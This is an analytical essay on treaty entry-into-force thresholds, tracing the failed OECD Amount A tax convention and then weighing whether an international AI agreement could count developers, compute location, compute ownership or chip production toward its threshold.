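The seven-year review also determines whether Amount A should apply to more companies. If its findings are favourable, the revenue threshold falls from €20 billion to €10 billion. The review covers matters such as whether countries have given relief on time, whether disputes have been resolved promptly and whether digital services taxes have been withdrawn.

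The lower threshold can take effect without a vote by the parties. Under Article 43, the review counts as successful three months after its completion unless a simple majority of the parties, or 20 parties with at least 600 points, object in writing. If either group objects, the parties have two years to fix the problems. The review then counts as successful unless a simple majority, or 25 parties with at least 700 points, object again.

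| Step | States needed | Points needed | Possible without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 30 | 600 | No |
| Setting the starting date | A majority of those that have ratified | 600 | No |
| Continuing after a withdrawal | No minimum | 550 | No, on the Annex I points |
| First objection | A majority of parties, or 20 parties | None for a majority, 600 for the 20 | Only by a majority |
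| Second objection | A majority of parties, or 25 parties | None for a majority, 700 for the 25 | Only by a majority |

These rules favour the lower threshold. Most parties would probably be countries with few or no parent companies, which would gain revenue if more groups came into scope, so a majority is unlikely to object. The points-based route is meant for the parent companies' home countries, but it is hard to use. The United States, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany together hold 683 Annex I points. That is enough for a first objection if 15 other parties join them, but a second would require 20 other parties and 17 more points.

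A successful second objection would terminate the convention unless a simple majority of the parties voted within three months to keep it. Each party would have one vote, so countries with no parent companies could outvote those with nearly all of them. The convention might still end, because by then the initial five years would be over and the United States could end it by withdrawing.

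## The Amount A tax convention: what happened from 2021 to 2026

No government has applied the Amount A rules, because the OECD has not opened the convention for signature. Inclusive Framework members agreed on the outline of Amount A in October 2021 and then missed four target dates for signing. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025. As of December 2026, governments are negotiating a different tax treaty at the United Nations. More than a dozen of them tax large digital companies on their own and risk American tariffs for doing so.

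### Four missed signing dates

The October 2021 deal had two parts, which the OECD called pillars. Pillar One contained Amount A, and Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals. All of the Inclusive Framework's 140 members except Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka accepted the deal.

A change in the American position had made agreement possible. In 2019 the first Trump administration suggested letting companies choose whether the new rules would apply to them, but other governments rejected the idea. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed covering about a hundred of the largest and most profitable groups in almost any industry. American technology companies would still pay, as the Europeans wanted, but they would no longer be the only target.

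The timetable then slipped repeatedly.

| Date of announcement | Planned signing | Planned entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| July 2022 | First half of 2023 | 2024 |
| July 2023 | By the end of 2023 | 2025 |
| December 2023 | By the end of June 2024 | No date |

In July 2023, 138 of the 143 members at the time accepted the third timetable, according to the accounting firm EY's alert *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023). The OECD published the convention's text that October, partly so that governments could start their internal procedures and settle the remaining disputes. The text and its explanatory documents ran to almost 900 pages. Brazil, Colombia and India recorded their disagreements in footnotes.

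Their main objection concerned withholding taxes, which local companies must deduct from payments abroad, such as royalties, and pass to their government. The July 2022 draft reduced a country's Amount A profit if it already taxed a group's high profits, but ignored withholding taxes when doing so. The 2023 text counted them, as EY and other business advisers had urged.

Suppose a country with a 25 per cent corporate tax rate collects €10 million in withholding tax from a group whose profits there are already high. The convention treats the €10 million as tax on €40 million of profit, and normally counts 85 per cent of that, or €34 million. It then reduces the country's Amount A profit by 35 per cent of the €34 million, or about €12 million, which costs the country about €3 million in tax. If the group has relatively few staff and little equipment there, the reduction can be 90 per cent of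 the €34 million, which costs the country nearly €8 million. The rule would not apply in the first two years, but a country that relied on withholding taxes could expect to gain much less from Amount A in the long run.

India is the only one of the three objectors with any points, and it has far too few to keep the convention from reaching 600. But the Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, so the objectors could delay the text, because a coverage threshold limits small countries' power only once a text is agreed and ready to ratify.

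In 2024 the main argument shifted to Amount B, a companion scheme to standardise the taxable profits of subsidiaries that do routine marketing and distribution. The United States wanted a binding version, which India in particular resisted. The June deadline passed without a final text.

### The conditional pause on digital services taxes

In the October 2021 deal, members also agreed not to impose any newly enacted digital services tax until the end of 2023 or until the convention entered into force, whichever came first. Governments that already had such taxes could keep them for the time being. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom made a separate deal with the United States, which had prepared tariffs in response to their taxes. The five countries agreed to let companies deduct part of the digital services tax they paid in the meantime from their future Amount A tax, and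 the United States dropped the tariffs.

In July 2023 the members agreed to extend the pause to the end of 2024, but only if at least 30 jurisdictions with at least 60 per cent of the parent companies signed the convention before the end of 2023. If they made enough progress in 2024 towards implementing it, they could extend the pause again by up to a year.

These were the figures for entry into force, applied to signatures instead of ratifications. Weighting the signatures by parent companies made sense because the pause mainly benefited the companies' home countries. If those countries did not sign, the governments holding off on their own taxes could impose them. Canada, which planned a tax from 2024, thought even a conditional extension was too much to ask and refused to accept the July statement.

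The extension therefore depended on the United States, as entry into force did. But an American president can sign a treaty without Senate approval, so the Biden administration could have supplied the missing share by signing.

The United States never had the opportunity to sign, because the OECD had neither opened the convention for signature nor set a date for a ceremony. On the day the OECD published the text, the US Treasury had also asked for public comments by 11 December, less than three weeks before the deadline. The members had made the pause depend on signatures before they had a text to sign, and the condition failed even though no government had refused to sign.

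Most governments held off on new taxes after the pause ended. The United States and the five European countries extended their separate agreement until June 2024. Canada enacted its tax that June and backdated it to 2022, and in August the United States challenged the tax under the North American trade agreement. After mid-2024, fear of American retaliation did more than any agreement to deter governments from introducing new taxes.

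### Sixty-seven votes in the Senate

The Biden administration supported Amount A, but ratifying it would have been much harder than signing it. Two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so they would have needed at least 16 Republican votes, and Republicans in Congress were hostile to the deal.

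Congress could in principle have approved the convention by an ordinary law, which would have needed majorities in both houses and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023, so this route was hardly more promising. The administration never submitted the convention to Congress.

Under the 600-point threshold and the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties, 34 U.S. senators could prevent the convention from entering into force for any country.

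### The American withdrawal and the tariff threats

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump said in a memorandum that the previous administration's commitments under the global tax deal had no effect in the United States unless Congress approved them. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, he objected that the deal allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income" and limited American tax policy. The article discusses the minimum tax, but the memorandum covered the whole deal, including Amount A. The United States had not signed a treaty, so the memorandum did not end any legal obligation.

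Like the Biden administration, the second Trump administration opposed digital services taxes, but it no longer offered Amount A in exchange for their abolition. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries with such taxes. India abolished the last of its levies on digital companies that April. In June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada three days before companies were due to make their first payments under the Canadian tax, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later.

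A year later Trump went further. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. The tariff would override trade deals, and he would impose it immediately. He said some European countries were close to introducing a tax.

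It is unclear whether he could carry out the threat so quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a general 10 per cent tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days. A 100 per cent tariff would need another legal basis, most likely Section 301 of the Trade Act, which requires an investigation first. The United States investigated several of the older digital services taxes in 2020 and 2021, so it could probably act faster against those than against new ones.

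The threats have discouraged some governments but have not eliminated the taxes. Xinhua, citing American media, reports that more than a dozen countries have imposed them. The convention's commitment to abolish them has no force, and the separate European deal has expired.

Five years after the outline agreement, countries were still seeking a negotiated solution but were not asking for a signing date. In October 2026, participants in the OECD's global tax talks asked the organisation for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

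### The minimum tax, which needed no threshold

The minimum tax, the other half of the 2021 deal, made more progress. Governments introduced it through their own laws, without waiting for a treaty to enter into force. The European Union adopted a directive in late 2022, and the United Kingdom legislated in 2023. The tax applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and brings their tax in each country up to 15 per cent of their profits there.

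Suppose a group has its parent in country P and a subsidiary in country H, where it earns €100 million and pays 5 per cent in tax. It owes another 10 per cent, or €10 million, leaving aside an allowance for payroll and physical assets. The rules give governments three successive chances to collect it:

1. H can collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If H does not, P can collect it from the parent company.
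3. If P has not adopted the tax either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The countries using the undertaxed profits rule divide the money by a formula:

a country's share = 50 per cent × (its share of the group's employees) + 50 per cent × (its share of the group's tangible assets)

Both shares are of the totals for the countries using the rule. If France has 30 per cent of those employees and 50 per cent of those assets, its share is 40 per cent, and it collects €4 million.

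The undertaxed profits rule gives governments a reason to join that Amount A lacked. If P stays out, its company still pays the €10 million, but to other governments. As more countries adopt the rule, it becomes harder for a group to avoid, so staying out benefits P less. A few large markets could adopt the rule first without knowing how many others would follow.

Many of the parent companies were based in the United States, but it could not stop the minimum tax by refusing to adopt it, so it threatened to retaliate. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered raising taxes on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American corporate groups from parts of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the proposal.

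The Inclusive Framework's 147 members adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. From that year, groups with an American parent are exempt from the second and third steps, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. They still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate. If P in the example is the United States, H can still collect the €10 million, but no third country can collect it if H chooses not to.

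This weakens the tax for American groups. H previously had a reason to collect it, because another government would otherwise take the money. Now H can offer American groups a low rate again, and only the United States can tax those profits further. Groups based elsewhere remain subject to all three steps. Zorka Milin, who directs a campaign for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the package "waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. If the minimum tax had required adoption by countries with 60 per cent of the parent companies, the American withdrawal would probably have ended it.

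### The draft UN convention

By 2022, many developing countries had concluded that the OECD's negotiations did not serve them well. That year, the African Group, led by Nigeria, obtained a UN resolution to begin work on a tax treaty open to every state (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). In July 2026, negotiators published the first full drafts of a general convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes.

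The draft services protocol is the nearest equivalent to Amount A. It would let a country tax payments to foreign providers of automated digital services such as online advertising, search engines and cloud computing, even if the provider had no staff there. The provider's home country could tax the same income. Negotiators have not yet set the maximum rates at which the customer's country could tax the payments.

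Each protocol to the general convention sets its own rule for entry into force. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) reports that the July draft of the services protocol requires a minimum number of ratifications but leaves the number blank. The draft therefore follows the more common practice of counting states.

Weighting the states by parent companies would let the protocol's opponents block it. Bajpai lists eight countries that voted against the terms of reference for the negotiations: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These eight hold 599 of the 999 points on the Amount A list, so any threshold above about 40 per cent would require at least one of them to join. IISD, a Canadian think tank, noted in November 2025 that the United States had taken no part in the talks. The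 United States has said that it will reject the result.

A threshold based on the number of countries is more practical here than it would have been for Amount A, because a customer's country could collect the new tax without help from the provider's home country, by requiring local customers to withhold a percentage of each payment. The African Group considers withholding necessary for countries that cannot realistically audit a foreign company's profits.

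A tax on payments ignores the provider's costs, so it can exceed the profit. If a company makes a profit of €8 on a payment of €100, a withholding tax of 10 per cent takes €10. Countries including France, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom raised this kind of objection in August, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the talks. The draft would let companies choose to pay tax on a "reasonable allocation" of their profits instead, but IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that delegates from Switzerland, France and Kenya found that alternative inadequate.

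Existing tax treaties are another obstacle because many of them prevent the customer's country from taxing this income. European governments want each participant to choose which of its treaties the protocol will override. The African Group rejects full freedom of choice, and Ghana said that little would remain of the protocol if its core rules were optional. Participants also cannot change their treaties with the United States without its consent.

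The protocol might still reach some American companies, because it applies to residents of participating states and many American companies sell to foreign customers through Irish subsidiaries. If Ireland joined and accepted the override of its treaties, other participants could tax those subsidiaries' income. Ireland's participation could therefore matter more than that of a country with many parent companies but few such subsidiaries, a difference that neither a count of participating states nor Amount A's points would measure.

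The July draft from the UN talks also covers digital services taxes, and IISD reports that delegates seemed to agree that it should. Participants could then keep such taxes within the protocol's limits, whereas the Amount A convention would have abolished them. France and Spain pointed out that their courts classify these taxes as indirect, which could cause legal difficulties at home if a treaty treated them like income taxes.

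Negotiators try to decide by consensus, but if they fail, a simple majority can adopt a protocol. The official leading the services talks told delegates in August that a handful of OECD countries did not amount to a majority. Belgium's delegate replied that if the majority simply decided, dissenting countries had no reason to contribute. A few European delegates stayed away for part of an afternoon. A majority can adopt a text over such objections, and a low threshold for the number of ratifications can let it enter into force, but the countries where digital companies are resident can still refuse to ratify it.

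The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026. Three more will follow in 2027, and the negotiators are due to send final texts to the UN General Assembly that September.

### Whether the threshold caused the failure

The 600-point threshold is one possible explanation for the failure of Amount A, because it gave the United States a veto that the Senate was likely to use. A lower threshold would have let other countries start by applying Amount A to their own multinationals.

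But the convention failed before the threshold could apply. In 2023 and 2024, objections to withholding taxes and the argument over Amount B were still holding up the text, so it was not open for signature and nobody could ratify it. At most, the threshold had an indirect effect, since governments had less reason to make difficult concessions for a convention that the Senate would probably reject.

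The other governments were also free to change the threshold after the American withdrawal. The eleven remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership changed theirs in 2018, fourteen months after the United States left. Nearly two years after Trump's memorandum, no group of countries has changed the threshold for Amount A.

The convention's rules help to explain why. If a country that should give relief from double taxation stays out, the convention reduces what its treaty partners can tax. Suppose Spain would be entitled to tax €100 million of an American group's profit, and the United States should relieve double taxation on 70 per cent of it. Spain has a tax treaty with the United States, so if the United States stayed out, Spain could tax only €30 million but would still have to abolish its digital services tax on the group. Unlike the eleven Pacific countries, which could still exchange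 tariff cuts, Spain would have lost much of what it was supposed to receive in return for giving up its tax.

The second explanation, that the convention could not have worked without the United States, is therefore the better one for this bargain, but it would be wrong as a general rule about international tax. The minimum tax still covers groups based in other countries, because it lets governments tax profits that a parent company's home country leaves untaxed. Governments could also have written an Amount A for non-American groups and kept their digital services taxes on American ones. This would have been workable under tax law, but it would have exposed those governments to American tariffs, which no change to the entry rule could have prevented.

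## Weighting an AI agreement by firms or computing power

An AI agreement could set its critical-mass threshold as a share of the companies that build the most capable models, or as a share of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run them. The main treaty drafts and proposals of 2025 and 2026 do neither. Under such a rule, the United States would have a blocking share by almost any measure. Whether China had one would depend on the measure and, at a threshold of 90 per cent, on which estimates negotiators used.

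### How the proposed agreements would start

Many AI proposals use a "compute threshold" to determine which models the rules cover, not which states must join before the rules take effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, explains that they set an amount of training compute and regulate any AI system that exceeds it.

One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and move AI chips into monitored facilities. The draft schedules a review conference for three years after the agreement enters into force, but sets no condition for entry into force. Article III makes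 the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which governs the agreement by consensus. According to the draft's commentary, no agreement would be viable unless both countries were parties.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a deal between these two countries that others would join later. If only the two negotiated it, the default rule of treaty law would require both to consent before it entered into force, so the draft in effect has a named list of two countries.

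Other proposals also start from particular states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a cap on training compute should end, and assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that control the supply of advanced chips. These states could refuse to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that hosts AI development without regulating it.

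The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is open to countries outside Europe, bases its threshold for entry into force on the number of states that ratify it. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reports that the convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

Only one of these proposals has a weighted threshold, based on GDP and population. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to form a coalition against the development of superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. They recommend that the agreement take effect once its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. On 2024 figures, the European Union and India together would meet both conditions, with roughly 21 per cent of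 GDP and 23 per cent of population.

At a threshold of 20 per cent, only a country with more than 80 per cent could block the agreement, so no country has a veto. The threshold mainly protects the early members. They would have to restrict trade with countries that carried on dangerous AI research, but only once the group was large enough for the restrictions to hurt those countries.

### Counting developers by headquarters

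The measure closest to Amount A's points would give each country a weight for every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) headquartered there. Amount A uses revenue and profit tests to determine which companies count, but there is no accepted definition of a frontier developer, so the result would depend heavily on who draws up the list.

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine were American, two South Korean and two from the United Arab Emirates, with one each from Canada, China and France. American developers make up 56 per cent of the list and Chinese developers 6 per cent. But the list omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading developers, and includes several companies that do not compete to build the largest models.

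If negotiators removed IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Naver, Samsung and the two Emirati developers, and added the three Chinese ones, there would be twelve firms, of which seven would be American, four Chinese and one French. China's share would rise from 6 to 33 per cent, although nothing in the industry had changed.

A technical cut-off could replace the argument over names, for example by counting every company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, starting with GPT-4. But developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so the count would rely on outside estimates. The best-known estimates are in a database of notable models published by Epoch AI, a research group. An August 2026 chart based on this database, by the technology and business writer Poleg, shows that the United States and China account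 for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

### Compute by location and by owner

Epoch AI also estimates where AI chips are, using customs records and figures for China's own production. According to figures published in October 2026 in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, covered large clusters of chips and put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent.

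Smuggling makes China's share of the world's computing power particularly uncertain. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China a share of about 12 per cent. The low smuggling estimate reduces this share to about 9 per cent, and the high one raises it to about 17. At a threshold of 90 per cent, China could block the agreement on the middle and high estimates but not on the low one.

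A count by location also does not show who uses the chips. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, the compute counts as Malaysia's. Counting by owner only partly solves this, because many developers rent chips. A chip that Amazon owns may be training another company's model. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a threshold based on owners could give considerable weight to companies that train no frontier models.

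Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, the latest date in its ownership figures, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The United States therefore has at least 71 per cent by this measure, and more once other American owners are included.

China's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether one counts the chips or measures their electrical power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 5.5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures power, and puts China's share at about 11 per cent. Another 3.36 million chips, or 17 per cent of the world's total, belong to smaller companies or to owners whom Epoch AI could not identify, which is a larger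 share than China's by either measure.

### Chip production

Chip factories are much easier to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chip makers do not publish full lists of how many chips each customer bought, but a threshold based on production would not need them.

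Negotiators would still have to choose which stage of production to count. Nvidia, which designs chips and has TSMC make them, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon account for much of the rest, so a count by designer would favour the United States. A count of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, would give the Netherlands 100 per cent, because the Dutch company ASML is their only maker. TSMC has also begun to make AI chips in Arizona, so a count by factory location would give some of TSMC's weight to the United States, while a count by parent company would leave all of it with Taiwan.

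### Blocking shares at 60, 80 and 90 per cent

The table applies the blocking-share formula to these figures. To block alone at the three thresholds, a country needs a share of more than 40, 20 and 10 per cent respectively.

| Measure | Main shares (per cent) | Can block at 60 | Can block at 80 | Can block at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, Seoul list | United States 56, South Korea 12.5, UAE 12.5, China 6 | United States | United States | United States, South Korea, UAE |
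| Developers, list of twelve | United States 58, China 33, France 8 | United States | United States, China | United States, China |
| Compute by location | United States 72, China about 10 | United States | United States | United States, perhaps China |
| Compute by owner | United States at least 71, China 5.5 or 11 | United States | United States | United States, perhaps China |
| Chip fabrication by parent company | Taiwan nearly all | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |

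On the Seoul list, a threshold of 90 per cent gives South Korea and the United Arab Emirates a veto but leaves China without one. Few negotiators would want that result, which comes entirely from using a list drawn up for another purpose.

The United States has enough of the world's compute to meet a 60 per cent threshold alone. With China it would have 82 per cent, but it could also reach 80 per cent without China by adding less than half of the remaining countries' compute. A threshold is supposed to assure each participant that the others who matter have joined, but a threshold of 80 per cent of compute would not assure the American government that China had. To make China indispensable, the threshold would have to exceed 90 per cent if measured by the location of compute, or 67 per cent if measured by the list of twelve developers.

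Counting fabrication also creates a legal difficulty. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not ratify an ordinary treaty. If its share stayed in the total but could not count towards the threshold, the agreement could never start. The problem is milder for Hong Kong's points in the Amount A convention, because China can choose to bring them in. Beijing might claim the same right over Taiwan's weight, but Taiwan and the United States would surely reject that claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that Taiwan could instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. Taiwan has a similar arrangement for its nuclear facilities, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A weighted entry clause would have to state that such a declaration counts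 towards the threshold.

Negotiators could also assign the weights directly to companies. The five largest owners hold an average of 14 per cent of the world's computing power each, so with a 90 per cent threshold, at least one of them could block the agreement alone.

### The Paris Call as a test of counting firms

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies in Paris signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), usually called the Paris Call. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. Governments and companies are also to share information about serious incidents. The declaration has no entry condition, so no signatory's promises depend on who else signs. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*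 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak.

Canada and the Netherlands have published different lists of the declaration's signatories. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), Canada named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which could explain the additions but not the omission. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

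If the Paris Call had required a minimum share of frontier developers to join, its coverage would have depended on whether a developer counted when it signed for itself or when its home government signed.

| Who must sign for a developer to count | Seoul list (16) | List of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 5, or 31 per cent | 4, or 33 per cent |
| Its home government | 2, or 12.5 per cent | 1, or 8 per cent |
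| Its home government, if the United States also signed | 11, or 69 per cent | 8, or 67 per cent |

The Paris Call would have missed even a 60 per cent threshold by a wide margin under either rule. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom would not have raised its coverage, because no company on either list has its headquarters there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Adding Google and Meta as companies would raise coverage to 44 per cent of the Seoul list and 50 per cent of the list of twelve, still short of 60.

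An American signature would be enough to reach 60 per cent on both lists, even without any Chinese developer. Counting by government signature differs from counting by company signature because companies cannot ratify treaties, and their signatures on the Paris Call create no legal duty that another signatory could enforce through a treaty. If the United States joined a binding agreement, it would have to apply the rules to Google and Meta whether or not those companies had agreed. On Canada's list, only Cohere and Mistral have home governments that also signed.

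A plain count of companies would also have been misleading, because Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, would each count as much as OpenAI. Weighting by compute ownership would correct that but create another distortion, because only Microsoft has signed among the five largest owners, and developers that rent much of their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would add little.

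### How fast shares change

Negotiators in trade and tax can use figures that are several years old. The Amount A points, for example, are to remain fixed until seven or eight years after the convention starts. Computing power is growing too quickly for that. Stanford HAI reports that the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it multiplies by almost 11 in two years, which was the minimum wait before the Trans-Pacific Partnership could start without all its signatories. The chips counted in a base year would by then provide only about 9 per cent of the total.

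If world compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, a country that started with 10 per cent of it and added nothing would end with 3 per cent. If the country's own capacity grew fivefold, its share would rise to 15 per cent, enough to veto an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took about four months to build. A government could therefore acquire a blocking share while others were still ratifying, and the prospect of a veto might lead it to build faster.

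The Information Technology Agreement avoided out-of-date figures by having the WTO Secretariat use the latest data at a single meeting. An AI agreement could do the same if governments moved as quickly as they did in 1997. If ratification took longer, nobody could know at signature which countries would be needed to reach the threshold. National shares may change more slowly than these extremes suggest, since most countries are expanding at once. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will grow from about 11 to 15 per cent by 2031, which would turn its uncertain veto under a 90 per cent threshold into a clear one.

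### Chips that governments can hide or move

Trade statistics have gaps, but exporters and importers both report most shipments, so comparing their records can reveal what is missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips.

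Data centres are hard to trace too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. It was looking for the largest sites, so a full search would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

A monitored agreement would improve these figures, because its members would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors. But most of that information would arrive after the agreement had entered into force, and it is needed beforehand to calculate whether the threshold has been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends that states use their intelligence services and share information voluntarily before entry into force. This could give the American and Chinese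 governments some confidence in each other's totals, but it would be a poor basis for a public calculation that a hostile government could dispute. Governments would also have reason to exaggerate their capacity if they wanted a veto, or to understate it if they planned to keep a secret reserve.

### What a small outsider could do

Participants in a tariff agreement lose very little if outsiders account for only 1 per cent of trade. But in an agreement to prevent dangerous AI systems, the danger from outsiders depends on the absolute amount of compute they have, not their share of the total.

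One per cent of the world's compute is about 171,000 H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so together they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰. In practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of this. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, would take about 41 hours:

10²⁵ ÷ (171,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 148,000 seconds

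This assumes the outsider could connect all its chips, and the largest models now need considerably more. But MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs a tenth of that size. An agreement with 99 per cent coverage could leave one country able to break the agreement's central rule many times a week.

The problem would grow as training methods improved. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years it would be a twenty-seventh, and about 6,300 chips could do in 41 hours what had taken 171,000 chips the same time. Satellites cannot reliably detect a data centre that small. Partly for this reason, the draft would restrict research into more efficient methods.

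In a separate defence of the draft, MIRI accepts that a single project outside the agreement could make the members' restraint useless. It argues that partial participation could still work if the members controlled the supply of chips. Outsiders would then be unable to replace chips that wore out or became obsolete, or to rent members' data centres in secret. This would require the countries that already have very large numbers of chips to join, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

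Koopmanschap and Barten support part of this argument. They find that tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them, but that finding existing chips becomes intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Control over supply would therefore do little about chips that governments had hidden before the agreement began. Still, if MIRI is right about supply, covering chip production matters more than covering compute, and the drafters could simply name the few countries that each stage of production depends on.

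The objection to partial coverage is much weaker for an agreement like the Paris Call. If OpenAI and Anthropic warn governments about a serious incident, the warning is useful whether or not Google has promised to do the same. Such an agreement needs a threshold less, for much the same reason that the E-Commerce Agreement could omit a minimum trade share.

### Naming the states or counting them

The best argument for a named list is that it secures the participation of particular countries without any statistics. MIRI wants both the United States and China in the agreement. A compute threshold would guarantee this only if it were above 90 per cent, and even then a new estimate might remove the guarantee. A one-sentence clause requiring both countries to ratify would guarantee it regardless of smuggled chips or new data centres.

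MIRI modelled much of its draft on arms control treaties, which offer two precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. It is still not in force thirty years later because several of those states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Every country on a named list can block the treaty from entering into force, so this approach works best when the list is short.

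A list can also go out of date. If another country built a large AI industry after signature, an agreement between the United States and China could enter into force without that country. The drafters could reduce that risk by also requiring a minimum number of other ratifications, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, but the new competitor might not be among them.

No entry rule can make the United States want to join. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way the American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and thinks advocates of an international ban on superintelligence have yet to explain how one could come about. His criticism applies to both MIRI's draft and the middle-power coalition. The coalition could at least start without American consent, but the United States could then press its members one at a time, as it pressed Canada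 over its digital services tax in 2025.

A threshold based on the number of states suits agreements that benefit their members even if the largest AI powers stay out. The Council of Europe's convention can take effect with five ratifications, even if none of the five countries has a frontier developer. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are in use, and Norway can do this for its own citizens whatever the United States decides. But five such countries could not stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China.
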